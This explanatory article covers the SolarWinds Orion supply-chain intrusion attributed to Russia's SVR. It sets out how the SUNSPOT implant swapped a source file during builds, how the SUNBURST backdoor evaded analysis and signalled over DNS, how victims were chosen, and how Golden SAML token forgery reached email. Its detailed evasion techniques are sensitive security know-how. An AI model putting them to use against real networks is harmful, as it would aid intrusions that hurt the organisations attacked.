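# The SolarWinds supply-chain intrusion into US government agencies, 2019–2020

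## What was the SolarWinds intrusion?

The SolarWinds intrusion was an espionage operation against the US government and a number of private companies. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, broke into SolarWinds, a software company in Austin, Texas, and hid malicious code in updates for Orion, its software for monitoring and managing computer networks. SolarWinds released the updates between March and June 2020, unaware of the malicious code. Customers installed them as routine maintenance, and the SVR then selected targets among those customers, including nine federal agencies.

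The operation became public on 13 December 2020, when Reuters reported that hackers had been monitoring email at the Treasury and at a Commerce Department agency that works on internet and telecommunications policy, according to Fortune's *Suspected Russian-backed hackers breached U.S. Treasury computers* (2020). FireEye, a cybersecurity firm that was itself a victim, published a technical description of the malicious code. The Department of Homeland Security told users to disconnect SolarWinds' software, Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity expert quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), thought it could become "one of the most impactful espionage campaigns on record". SolarWinds' chief executive dated the intruders' first entry into the company's network to as early as January 2019, almost two years before the operation became public. *Federal Response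 to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, repeats that date.

### What Orion does

Few people outside IT departments had heard of SolarWinds, but its customer list included every branch of the US military and four-fifths of the Fortune 500, according to Turton (2020) in *Hackers used a little-known IT vendor to attack U.S. agencies*, and it had contracts with Britain's National Health Service, the European Parliament and NATO. Orion products brought in about $343 million in the first nine months of 2020, some 45% of the company's revenue, according to SolarWinds' *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice filed with the US securities regulator the day after the story broke.

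Orion monitors servers, routers and other equipment and gives administrators a view of the whole network. In an organisation with thousands of machines, this lets them notice when one fails, identify it and start fixing it.

Monitoring software needs a great deal of access. It has to reach most of the machines on a network, so the server it runs on holds something close to a map of that network. It often has to log in to those machines to read their condition or change their settings, and therefore usually stores account names and passwords for many of them. Ben Johnson, chief technology officer of the security company Obsidian Security, told Turton that global monitoring of this sort "has very trusted access".

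A monitoring server also appeals to intruders because security staff trust it. They expect it to contact machines all over the network all day and to exchange some data with its vendor, behaviour that would set off alarms if it came from an accountant's laptop. The SVR's programmers exploited this trust. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that the hidden code disguised its traffic as one of Orion's own reporting functions.

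### How a supplier becomes the way in

A supply-chain attack reaches its targets through a supplier's product. Similarly, a burglar who cannot get past a hotel's guards might tamper with its room safes at the factory that makes them. The hotel would then buy the safes, carry them past its own guards and install them. The burglar would also reach every other hotel that buys from the factory, which is a large part of the appeal.

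The intruders used an implant called SUNSPOT to tamper with SolarWinds' build server, the machine that turns the source code that programmers write into the program that the company ships. SolarWinds told investors that the malicious code had come in through the build system and was absent from the stored source code. A programmer who reread Orion's source code line by line would therefore not have found it.

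Code signing did not protect customers either, because the malicious code was already in the file when SolarWinds signed it. A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that a program came from its vendor and that nobody has altered it since the vendor signed it. It does not show whether someone tampered with the program before then. FireEye found SolarWinds' valid signature, dated 24 March 2020, on the file that carried the malicious code, so customers who followed good practice and checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

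The file contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a system that bypasses the normal checks. FireEye named it SUNBURST. A backdoor is of little use unless the intruder can operate it remotely, which requires command and control, a channel for sending orders to the malware and receiving data from it. Without that channel, the malware may remain on the system, but it can't receive orders or send back data. This matters for the victim count below, because some customers had SUNBURST on a server that could not reach the internet.

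Defenders depend on telemetry, the logs and sensor data from which they reconstruct what happened on a network. If an organization deletes this data every week, investigators cannot use it to establish that an intruder first got in months earlier. Federal investigators had this problem, and GAO lists among the lessons of the case that agencies had preserved very different amounts of data, which limited the evidence available.

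### How many victims were there?

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 of its customers could have received a compromised update and that the intruders actually compromised fewer than 100. An official of the National Security Council, the president's foreign and security policy staff, put the number of compromised federal agencies at nine. All three figures appear in the GAO report of January 2022.

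The figure of 18,000 is the best known, and people often mistake it for the number of victims. It comes from a notice of 14 December 2020, in which SolarWinds reported writing to about 33,000 Orion customers and estimated that fewer than 18,000 of them "may have had an installation" of the malicious version. Some later accounts were less cautious. Reuters' *IT firm at centre of global hack says fewer than 18,000 customers* used the word "compromised" in its headline, although the article referred only to customers who had downloaded the update. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) stated that nearly 18,000 customers "received" the update, but the full report nine months later changed this to "could have received".

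Of the 18,000 customers that downloaded the compromised update, the intruders broke into fewer than 100, or less than one in 180. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, published in May 2021, explains why most were not broken into. Some customers never installed the update. Others installed it on a server without internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact its operators. Of the customers whose servers were online, only a very small proportion showed any activity with the intruders' command-and-control server.

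SolarWinds' estimate of "fewer than 100" is close to the government's count. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser for cyber, said that nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies had been breached (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, 2021). SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low figure, though, and the sample it used could have missed some victims. The sample consisted of DNS data, the records that computers leave when they look up internet addresses. Initial reports had put the number of breached organisations above 250, according to SecurityWeek's coverage of the estimate.

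The two counts measure slightly different things, which may be why nine plus "about 100" is slightly more than "fewer than 100". SolarWinds counted customers the intruders hacked through SUNBURST. Government investigators were looking at the whole campaign, and CISA, the federal agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, said in its alert *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* that investigators were also examining entry points other than Orion. Neuberger also warned that more victims might turn up. Nearly a year later, GAO was still using nine and fewer than 100.

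The large number still matters because it measures exposure: the SVR could choose its victims from a very long list. When the US government responded in April 2021, the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) put the number of computer systems that the SVR could have spied on or disrupted at more than 16,000. That figure counts systems, not customers, and the fact sheet doesn't explain how the government arrived at it. A later update removed the backdoor, but SolarWinds warned that someone might already have compromised the server while the backdoor was there, so every exposed customer had to investigate, including those the intruders had never looked at.

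### Who did it?

The US government took four months to formally name a culprit. The press suspected Russia from the first day, relying largely on unnamed people familiar with the matter, while the companies that held the technical evidence were more cautious. FireEye gave the intruders a neutral label, UNC2452, and named no country. Krebs on Security had to withdraw a statement in *U.S. Treasury, Commerce Depts. Hacked Through SolarWinds Compromise* (2020) that FireEye had blamed APT29, the SVR hacking group also known as Cozy Bear. SolarWinds referred only to an "outside nation state" and said it had not independently verified the attacker's identity.

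FireEye did not explain its caution, but its findings suggest a reason. Analysts usually identify a hacking group by finding the same code or servers in two operations, and here there was little overlap to find. One of the programs that the intruders installed after SUNBURST shared no code with any previously seen malware, and in many cases they set up separate infrastructure for each victim. At the end of December, John Wetzel of Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on hacking groups, argued for holding back. In *SolarWinds Attribution* (Wetzel, 2020), he called attribution ahead of the evidence "premature and myopic" because it biases an analyst towards certain behaviours and suspects. For example, a defender who has already decided that the intruder is APT29 will search for APT29's known habits and may miss everything else.

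The government's attribution of the intrusion became more definite over several months. On 5 January 2021 the FBI, CISA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency described the intruder as "likely Russian in origin" and the operation as intelligence gathering, in CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021). Neuberger was still using nearly the same wording six weeks later, while the intelligence agencies finished their study. On 15 April the White House formally named the SVR as the perpetrator and said the intelligence community had "high confidence" in the finding.

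The fact sheet gives no evidence for the finding, so outsiders had to take it largely on trust. Some support came in May 2022, when a note added to FireEye's original post merged UNC2452 with APT29. The two-sentence note gives no reasons either, but it means that the analysts who first described the operation, and had at first held back, had come to share the government's view.

The United States imposed sanctions when it attributed the intrusion to Russia. The Treasury blacklisted six Russian technology companies for supporting the intelligence services' hacking, and it barred American financial institutions from buying new bonds directly from Russia's central bank, finance ministry or sovereign wealth fund. The United States also expelled ten people from the Russian diplomatic mission in Washington. FCW's *White House sanctions Russia over SolarWinds campaign, election interference* (2021)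 describes all ten as intelligence officers, but the White House said only that some of them were. These measures also punished Russia for interfering in the 2020 election and occupying Crimea, so it is impossible to tell how much of the punishment was for SolarWinds.

The United States does plenty of spying itself, but at the White House briefing Neuberger justified punishing this operation by arguing that it went beyond a single incident of espionage. She said the intruders had reached technology companies whose products could be used for further intrusions, and that access gathered for spying could be turned to disruption. GAO agrees that the intruders had the ability to do far more destructive things, but it describes their primary purpose as espionage and reports no destruction. The argument for treating SolarWinds as worse than spying therefore depends on what the SVR could have done.

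The Russian embassy denied any involvement within days of the disclosure. Turton quotes it as saying that Russia "does not conduct offensive operations in the cyber domain". This general denial does not address any details of the case, so it gives readers very little to weigh against the American finding.

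## How did malicious code get into a signed update?

The SVR spent more than a year inside SolarWinds before any customer received the backdoor. Its hackers read staff email, probably copied source code, and tested their method on a real Orion release. They then installed SUNSPOT on the build server, where it replaced one file during each Orion build, and SolarWinds signed and shipped the result.

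### From first access to the first bad update

The earliest trace of the intruders dates from January 2019. SolarWinds' forensic investigators found unauthorised access from that month, according to Merrigan and Phillips (2021), lawyers who answered the Senate Intelligence Committee's written questions on the company's behalf. The intruders had obtained login details and used them to explore SolarWinds' internal systems, including its Microsoft Office 365 accounts and the environment where its programmers worked.

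In its May 2021 update, SolarWinds described, with considerable uncertainty, what the intruders took. They got into some employees' email accounts. They also created and moved files that the company believes contained source code for Orion and other products, although it could not recover the contents. Another file may have held data from the customer portal, whose records include the internet addresses from which customers downloaded software and the hardware addresses of their registered Orion servers. If the intruders got those records, they had something close to a list of who ran Orion.

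The first known attempt to alter a build came on 12 September 2019, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which cites SolarWinds' published timeline. The October 2019 Orion release contained changes that SolarWinds believes were a test of whether the intruders could insert code into its products. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that this version went out to customers. The trial came months before SUNBURST and showed the intruders that altered code could pass through SolarWinds' entire build and release process without anyone stopping it.

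The copy of SUNSPOT that investigators recovered carries a build stamp of 20 February 2020. Programmers can falsify such stamps, and CrowdStrike, one of the security companies that investigated the breach for SolarWinds, calls the date only "likely". But SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, also gives that day as the start of the SUNBURST insertions. The company describes the February tool as an updated version, which implies that an earlier version had inserted code in the autumn of 2019.

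The bad updates were available for download from late March to early June 2020, according to GAO. Three versions of Orion carried the backdoor. In June the intruders removed it from SolarWinds' systems, and later releases were clean. SolarWinds gives no reason for the removal. The intruders may have stopped because they already had more customers to choose from than they could use, and each further build gave programmers another chance to notice something odd.

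### Why accounts give two different start dates

Some accounts of the intrusion begin in September 2019 and others in January 2019. The September date was published first. It comes from SolarWinds' first timeline, released in January 2021, which started with the earliest suspicious activity its investigators had found by then, on 4 September 2019. Krebs on Security reported that as the day the attackers first compromised the development environment. SolarWinds had said the date came from its "current investigations", but accounts often left out this caveat.

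Four months later, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, who had become SolarWinds' chief executive that January, told the RSA Conference, a large security industry event, that investigators had traced the intruders' presence in the network back to January 2019. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds CEO* (2021) notes that this moved the start back by eight months. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later used the new date too, and its notice *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown* (2023) refers to a "nearly two-year long cyberattack".

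January 2019 is therefore the better date, but the evidence indicates only that the intruders were inside by then. Merrigan and Phillips said the investigators could not tell whether anyone had got in earlier, because too little data survived from that period.

### SUNSPOT step by step

A build server gathers the current source files and runs a compiler, which turns them into software a computer can run. SUNSPOT acted in the short time after the files were gathered and before the compiler read them.

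CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes in detail how the malware of the same name swapped a file during the build. The hard part was doing this for months without causing a build to fail, because a failed build would have led SolarWinds' programmers to look for the cause. Most of the malware's design went into preventing build failures.

SUNSPOT started automatically whenever the build server did, so it survived reboots. To blend in with the server's other files, it used a name resembling that of an ordinary Windows component and disguised its encrypted log as one from VMware, a common brand of software for running virtual machines. It also gave itself the right to read other programs' memory, which it needed for its next step.

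Every second, SUNSPOT searched the list of running programs for Microsoft's standard build tool. It checked this often because it had to change the source file before the compiler read it. If it had checked once a minute, the compiler might have read the genuine file first, and the update would have shipped without the malicious code.

SolarWinds could use the same build tool for other software, so SUNSPOT checked whether the tool was building Orion. It did this by searching the instructions the tool had received at startup for the location of the Orion project. It left other builds alone, which kept the intruders' code out of products where it would have been useless to them and might have broken something. SolarWinds says it found no SUNBURST in more than 70 of its other products and tools.

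SUNSPOT then checked that the Orion source file it was about to replace was the version the attackers had prepared for. It calculated the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes, and compared it with a value the attackers had stored in advance. If a SolarWinds programmer had edited the file in the meantime, the hashes would have differed and SUNSPOT would have left the file unchanged. Replacing the edited file with a backdoored copy of the old version could have made the build fail, because the old code might no longer have been compatible with the rest of Orion.

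SUNSPOT stored the replacement file in encrypted form and checked it against a second fingerprint. This check guarded against a decryption error, which would have fed garbage to the compiler.

Because of these checks, any ordinary edit to the one file that SUNSPOT targeted would have stopped the attack until the attackers prepared a new version. They evidently would rather miss a build than break one. This also suggests that they had to keep up with changes to Orion's source code, which would help explain why they wanted copies of it.

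If both fingerprints matched, SUNSPOT saved a copy of the genuine file, wrote the malicious version under a temporary name and moved it into the genuine file's place. CrowdStrike doesn't explain the temporary name, but it was probably meant to keep the compiler from reading a half-written file. SUNSPOT could replace several files this way, but the copy CrowdStrike examined replaced only one, from the part of Orion that handles inventory.

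The intruders also wrote the replacement to avoid notice. Compilers print warnings about code that looks careless or suspicious, and programmers may read them in the build logs. The intruders put instructions around their additions that switched the warnings off and then on again, so nothing about the new lines appeared in the log. They used one of Orion's existing functions to start SUNBURST in the background, and wrote the code so that Orion would ignore an error in starting it. If SUNBURST had failed to start, Orion would not have crashed, and the customer would have had no reason to call SolarWinds about it.

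After that, SUNSPOT waited for the build tool to finish, put the genuine file back and deleted its spare copy. Anyone who then opened the source file on the build server would have found exactly what SolarWinds' programmers had written, but the finished product now contained the backdoor.

The intruders designed SUNSPOT so that they could shut it down without breaking the build. Killing it partway through a swap could have left the source code half altered, so SUNSPOT checked for a hidden signal from its operators and, on receiving it, would finish any swap in progress before quitting. It logged errors by step number only, which let the operators find out what had gone wrong but meant little to anyone who didn't know the malware.

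CrowdStrike infers from this that the intruders understood how SolarWinds built Orion before they wrote SUNSPOT. That would help explain their long stay in the network, since an outsider could not have known which file to replace or what its fingerprint should be.

### Why the signature gave no protection

SolarWinds signed Orion after the build, when SUNBURST was already inside, and the signing system could not detect that the product differed from what the programmers had written. The intruders therefore did not need to steal the signing key or forge anything. SolarWinds' own update system delivered the file, so they did not need to trick customers into visiting a fake download site either.

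Ramakrishna (2021), in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna*, conceded to the Senate Intelligence Committee that SolarWinds's code-signing practices "have proven to be inadequate". He promised additional checks that finished releases match the source code. Such checks could have exposed the swapped file, unless the intruders had also gained access to the machine running them.

Senator Ron Wyden asked SolarWinds about two outside evaluation schemes that matter to government buyers: Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, and the Defense Department's list of approved products. SolarWinds had obtained approval for earlier versions of Orion under both schemes, but had submitted none of the three versions that contained SUNBURST. Merrigan and Phillips explained that only some versions are evaluated because an evaluation can take up to a year. A government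 office could therefore buy an approved product, install updates as good practice requires, and end up running a version that no evaluator had seen.

SolarWinds doubted that a Common Criteria evaluation would have made any difference, because evaluations at Orion's level do not include deep penetration testing, in which testers attack a product to find its weaknesses. The company said it could not judge whether the Defense Department's tests would have helped, because it did not know the detailed plans. SolarWinds had some interest in saying that standard tests could not have found the SUNBURST backdoor, but its answer on Common Criteria is easy to believe, given how much trouble the attackers had taken to hide it.

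### Did the intruders alter the stored source code?

Some accounts place the tampering earlier, in the source code repository, which stores a program's code and the history of every change to it. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, quotes Jeff Horne, chief security officer of the company Ordr, as saying that the intruders added the backdoor to a file in Orion's repository, and that SolarWinds then built, tested and signed the update as usual.

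A malicious swap on the build server leaves no entry in the repository's record of who changed what. A colleague therefore has no entry to question, and an investigator has none to find later.

The evidence favours the build server as the place where the code was inserted. SolarWinds says that the intruders did not modify its repository, and CrowdStrike found SUNSPOT, the tool that swapped in the malicious code. Horne was not part of the investigation that SolarWinds describes, and the article gives no evidence for his version. Both SolarWinds and a firm working for it had reason to prefer an account in which a sophisticated attacker got round the company's code reviews. But SUNSPOT is hard to explain on Horne's version, because intruders who had already put the backdoor in the repository would have had no use for a program that inserts it during each build and then restores the clean file.

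Some of the confusion probably comes from loose wording. Krebs on Security says the intruders changed Orion's source code, which is correct if it means they changed the copy on the build server while the build ran. They also seem to have taken copies of stored source code, but they didn't need to change it.

### How did the intruders first get into SolarWinds?

Nobody has established this. SolarWinds' investigators narrowed the possibilities to three likely routes, without ruling out others:

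- The intruders may have used a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the maker of the product doesn't yet know about, in another company's software or equipment.
- They may have guessed a password by brute force, for instance by trying a few common passwords against many accounts.
- They may have tricked an employee into giving up login details, by a fraudulent email or a booby-trapped website.

SolarWinds did exclude one embarrassing possibility, that the intruders came in through a known flaw that the company had failed to patch.

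The hackers behind the campaign were capable of using at least the first two routes. CISA found that the intruders got in by guessing passwords in some of the related incidents it investigated. The FBI, DHS and CISA describe a separate case in which the SVR used a zero-day flaw in a virtual private network (VPN) device, which staff use to connect to an office network from outside. These cases make both routes plausible at SolarWinds but do not show that the SVR used either there.

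The SEC gave a more specific account when it sued SolarWinds for fraud in October 2023. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2023), the intruders connected through SolarWinds' VPN in January 2019, using a device that the company did not manage. Holland & Knight (2023), a law firm that summarised the suit, adds that they used stolen credentials. A network engineer had pointed out in June 2018 that the VPN accepted unmanaged devices, and he later warned that someone exploiting this "can basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". The SEC alleges that, once inside, the intruders moved between software development zones, tampered with access privileges and disabled antivirus software (Insurance Journal, 2023).

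These are allegations in a lawsuit, though the engineer's warning is close to what happened. Even if the SEC is right about the VPN, the first entry remains unexplained, because the intruders could have obtained the stolen credentials by guessing, by deception or during an earlier break-in that left no trace. The SEC calls the VPN connection the earliest confirmed access and says the intruders may have got in before then by other means. Its account is compatible with all three of SolarWinds' possible explanations.

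Investigators could not establish that the intruders guessed a password, so there is no basis for blaming the operation on any particular one, although weak passwords are a popular explanation for the breach. The SEC accused SolarWinds of failing to enforce strong passwords on all its systems, which would have made guessing easier.

The next stage is only slightly clearer. According to TechTarget's *The SolarWinds attacks*, Ramakrishna said in February 2021 that the intruders had compromised the company's Office 365 environment before they reached the Orion environment. That doesn't explain how they got into the Orion environment. CrowdStrike's published analysis starts with SUNSPOT already on the build server and does not explain how the intruders put it there.

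How the intruders first got in may never be known, because SolarWinds did not have enough data from early 2019 to reconstruct the entry. The intruders also tried to leave little evidence. SolarWinds' *Findings From Our Ongoing Investigations* (2021) lists disabling audit logs and deleting files and programs after use among their techniques.

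## What did the backdoor do inside a customer's network?

SUNBURST stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation, then checked what kind of machine it was on and sent out the name of the network. In most cases, it then received a command to shut down permanently. At fewer than 100 customers, the SVR's operators used it to install a separate set of tools.

### Two weeks of waiting

Orion worked as usual for an administrator who installed the update, while SUNBURST ran inside it. The backdoor, which Microsoft calls Solorigate, had almost 4,000 lines of code, according to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack*. SUNBURST's programmers avoided suspicious words and chose names that matched the rest of Orion, so even someone reading the code might have missed it.

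When SUNBURST first ran, it checked the age of its own file, and it did nothing more until the file was 12 to 14 days old. FireEye found that it picked the exact threshold at random. An organisation that tested the update on a spare machine for a few days would have found nothing. By the time the backdoor became active, few people would have connected odd behaviour with an update from two weeks earlier.

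Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020) explain in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* that SUNBURST then checked whether the machine belonged to a Windows domain, the central directory in which an organisation keeps its users and computers, and stopped if it didn't. An office server normally belongs to a domain, but a malware analyst's isolated test machine often doesn't. The backdoor also stopped if the domain's name contained "test" or any of several names that the three FireEye analysts suspect belong to SolarWinds' own internal networks. SolarWinds' engineers knew well what Orion's traffic should look like, so the intruders had good reason to keep the backdoor inactive there.

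The last checks looked for security software. Microsoft reported in December that the backdoor shut down if any check failed, but a few days later Eckels and colleagues reported that SUNBURST paused and tried again later if it detected certain analysis tools. If it found certain security services, it changed a Windows setting so that they would not start after the next reboot, and from then on ignored them, so running one of those products did not necessarily protect a customer.

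The intruders had stored the names of these tools only as hashes, fingerprints like the one SUNSPOT used to recognise its target file. A hash can't be reversed, so analysts had computers guess names and hash each guess until it matched. Volunteers donated the computing power, and every hash had been cracked by the end of December 2020.

### Messages hidden in address lookups

SUNBURST sent its first messages through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to find the numerical address that matches a web address. A computer sends a query to a DNS server, and if that server doesn't have the address, it passes the query along until it reaches the server responsible for the domain. Computers send these queries all day, so a few extra from a busy monitoring server are easy to miss.

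The intruders owned a domain and ran the server that answered lookups for it. SUNBURST looked up names within that domain, each beginning with a string of seemingly random letters and digits that encoded a message. The early messages contained an identification number for the machine and the name of the victim's Windows domain, split over several lookups if it was long. Windows domain names often include the organisation's own name, so the operators could usually tell which company or agency they had reached.

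SUNBURST also received its instructions through DNS. A DNS answer is a numerical address. SUNBURST compared this address with a built-in list of ranges, each standing for an instruction, instead of trying to connect to it. The last part of the address set how long the backdoor should wait before its next query, from half an hour to a month.

DomainTools, a company that tracks internet domains, found that the intruders acquired this domain in December 2019. The name already existed, and its previous owner had probably let it expire. It resembled the address of a cloud-hosting service. The intruders had it ready on 27 February 2020, a week after the likely build date of SUNSPOT.

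*Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor*, by the network-analysis software company Netresec, reproduces an exchange from a post on SolarWinds' user forum. Just after midnight GMT on 4 July 2020, an Orion server sent a lookup containing the name of its network, and the reply was an instruction to continue and send another lookup in about an hour. The next lookup reported that Carbon Black, a security product, was running, and the reply lengthened the wait to a day. The server sent three more lookups with no new information, and the reply to the last, early on 7 July, was an order to stop.

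### How the operators chose their victims

The operators could leave a backdoor waiting, switch it off or pursue the victim. The backdoor waited by default until they decided. To pursue a victim, they answered SUNBURST's query with an address from a special range. SUNBURST then queried again within one to three minutes, and the next answer contained the name of a different server to contact.

From then on, the backdoor communicated over ordinary web connections and disguised its messages as Orion's reports. Incoming commands were scattered among long strings of digits and letters in what looked like harmless data files. The operators could now list files, run programs, change settings or restart the machine, which Microsoft called "full access to the device".

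Outsiders can only infer how the operators chose which victims to pursue. Netresec's *Finding Targeted SUNBURST Victims with pDNS* cites a FireEye diagram in which the choice depends on whether the victim's network name looked interesting. The operators may also have considered the victim's defences. Eckels and colleagues associate the reports on security products with the backdoor's "active" mode, while Netresec says the backdoor sent them before the operators had decided. The July log supports Netresec, because that server reported its security product and the operators never pursued it. The operators could therefore have passed over a customer because of its defences, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

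By SolarWinds' estimates, the operators pursued about one in 180 of the possible recipients. But they could choose only among servers that had contacted them. If only half of the 18,000 backdoors had made contact, for instance, the operators would have pursued one in 90 of those servers, still passing over nearly all of them.

DNS lookups leave records with many network operators, so outsiders could partly reconstruct the selection. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that within days of the disclosure RedDrip Team, a Chinese security group, had decoded enough lookups to name nearly a hundred suspected victims. Such lists are easy to misread, because a decoded name shows only that the backdoor was present and could have received orders. The organisation in the July log could have appeared on one even though the operators had switched its backdoor off.

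Once the operators had chosen a victim, SUNBURST changed a single bit in its lookups to show that it was ready for a new server. Netresec's *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* lists 23 internal networks with this marker, found in a public collection of more than 35,000 lookups. They include networks at Cisco, Qualys and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, and one at Pima County, a local government in Arizona. The marker shows that the operators selected these networks, but not that they stole anything there.

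The entries in the table date from 14 May to 29 September 2020. Sixteen of the 23 networks first appear in May or June. The records are incomplete, but they suggest that the operators made most of their choices early.

### The second stage

Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) estimates that the intruders spent about a month selecting victims and preparing tools for each, and that they began hands-on work in May 2020. This fits the dates in Netresec's table.

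The attackers could have run the whole operation through SUNBURST, but each use of it risked drawing attention to Orion, so they preferred to install other malware and work through that. Microsoft saw them make this switch in only a limited number of cases, and describes how they kept SUNBURST separate from the other malware.

SUNBURST first wrote two files to the server's disk, a short script and a loader, which is a program that unpacks another program and runs it in memory. It then changed a Windows setting so that Windows, rather than SUNBURST, would run the script the next time it started a certain routine component. The script launched the loader and reversed the change. Because Windows keeps track of which program started which, its records linked the second-stage malware to an ordinary part of Windows. A defender who found that malware would have had no obvious reason to suspect Orion.

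The loader unpacked a customised version of Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that security testers use to imitate intruders. Investigators found several loaders, including one that FireEye named TEARDROP and another that the security company Symantec named Raindrop. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Releases New Info on SolarWinds Attack Chain*, SUNBURST delivered TEARDROP, while Raindrop appeared on other machines in networks the intruders had already compromised.

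Defenders usually share indicators of the malware they find, such as a file's fingerprint and the addresses it contacted, so that others can search their own networks for them. The intruders prepared for this by making each copy different. Microsoft found that they varied the file names, folders, control domains and timestamps from machine to machine, and even the passwords on archives of stolen data. No two copies of the Cobalt Strike program that Microsoft examined used the same control domain. Microsoft calls this variation "an incredible effort normally not seen with other adversaries". DomainTools concluded that blocking known indicators would fail against this group.

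FireEye reports that the intruders also gave their control servers the names of real machines on each victim's network and mostly used internet addresses in the victim's country. A login from one of these servers would therefore look like it came from an employee.

The attackers left some patterns. Every copy of Cobalt Strike carried a different identifying number, but Microsoft noticed that all the numbers began with the same digit. The borrowed machine names also appeared in security certificates that anyone scanning the internet could read, so FireEye advised organisations to search scan records for their own machine names at unfamiliar addresses. But defenders had to know about these patterns to look for them, and nobody had published them before December 2020.

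### Why restraint kept the operation hidden

The intruders could vary the second stage as much as they liked, but they could vary SUNBURST far less. All customers with the same Orion release had the same backdoor file, and every copy contacted the same control domain. If one customer had traced an intrusion to Orion and published the details, all the others could have checked for the backdoor within hours. Each additional victim therefore increased the risk that the intruders would lose access to all of them.

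Suppose each victim the intruders pursued had a one-in-1,000 chance of noticing them and tracing them to Orion. With 100 victims, the chance that none would do so is about 90% (0.999^100). With 18,000 victims, it is about one in 66 million (0.999^18,000). The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and real victims differed in how closely they watched their networks, but the gap is so large that pursuing fewer victims would still be much safer for the intruders if the exact figure were different.

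The attackers further reduced the risk of detection by switching off backdoors they did not want. A backdoor that requested instructions for months would have given administrators more chances to become suspicious of the unfamiliar domain. At the organisation in the July log, the lookups ended after three days.

Besides caution, the SVR probably chose so few victims because preparing separate malware and servers for each one takes a lot of work. It could hardly have done this for thousands of organisations. Microsoft suggests that the intruders removed SUNBURST from SolarWinds' build system in June because they had enough interesting targets by then. New customers were still installing the existing updates. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, saw lookups to the control domain from April to November 2020, peaking in July, and thinks slow installation could explain the pattern.

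### The off switch

The mechanism that the operators used to shut down SUNBURST on unwanted victims' networks also gave defenders a way to disable it. FireEye's analysts discovered that if the backdoor looked up its control domain and received an IP address in certain ranges, it shut down and changed its settings so that it would not run again. Whoever controlled the domain could return such an address to every copy that looked it up.

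On 15 December 2020, two days after the disclosure, Microsoft and its partners took control of the domain, according to Unit 42. GoDaddy, the domain's registrar, helped them point it to a Microsoft server whose address they had chosen to fall within one of the shutdown ranges. When an infected Orion server next made a lookup, it received this address and SUNBURST switched itself off without the customer having to do anything. KrebsOnSecurity noted that the companies running the domain could probably also see which organisations still had active infections.

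The kill switch came late for the victims the SVR cared about most. The last known selection of a victim in Netresec's table dates from the end of September, eleven weeks before the switch. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, called the takeover "no panacea", and FireEye warned that in the intrusions it had seen, the intruders had moved quickly to set up other ways in. The second-stage malware used different domains, so the kill switch did not affect it.

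An investigator could therefore infer very little from a disabled backdoor. The operators might have switched it off because the customer didn't interest them, or because they had finished with it and were using other access. After 15 December, the defenders might have disabled it. Eckels and colleagues warned that a disabled backdoor didn't prove that the intruders had not compromised the rest of the network.

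FireEye observed that the intruders routinely removed their backdoors once they could log in remotely with legitimate accounts, so some victims may have had no malware left to find. Shutting down SUNBURST did not stop intruders who had a working password.

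## How did the intruders get from one server to officials' email?

The intruders moved from the Orion server to the systems that control who may log in. At some victims, they stole the organisation's key for confirming its users' identities to outside services, which let them open an employee's mailbox without a password. At others, they used stolen administrator passwords or abused cloud permissions. They also reached the email of some victims that had no connection to Orion.

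### How single sign-on works

By 2020 many organisations had moved their email from their own machines to a cloud provider, often as part of Office 365, Microsoft's online package of email and office programs. An employee might use a dozen such services. With single sign-on, employees don't need a separate password for each service. They log in once, to a server that their employer runs, and can then use them all.

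When an official opens her mailbox, the email service redirects her browser to her agency's sign-on server, which checks her password and, if the agency requires one, a second factor such as a code from her phone. The server then creates a short message, called a token, that identifies her, and signs it with a private key, a secret number that the agency keeps on the server. Her browser passes the token to the email service, which checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key can check signatures but can't make them. If the signature is valid, the mailbox opens.

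The email service therefore relies entirely on the agency's server. The National Security Agency's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020), issued in the month of the disclosure, warns that an intruder who compromises the local systems that check users and sign tokens also exposes the cloud services that trust them.

### Forged sign-in tokens

Anyone who copies the private key can make tokens too. An intruder can put an official's name in a token, sign it on another computer and present it to the email service, which will find a valid signature. The token can name any user in the organisation, including an administrator. The security company CyberArk described this method in 2017 and called it Golden SAML, after SAML, the standard for such tokens.

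Passwords and second factors don't stop an intruder who can forge tokens, because the sign-on server checks both before it issues a token, and the intruder bypasses that server. Similarly, border guards check that a passport is genuine but don't repeat the passport office's enquiries, so they would probably admit someone who had stolen the office's printing equipment. Changing the official's password doesn't shut the intruder out either, since the forged token never depended on it, so the agency has to replace the key used to sign tokens.

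At SolarWinds the intruders had not needed to steal a signing key. In some of their victims' networks they did steal one.

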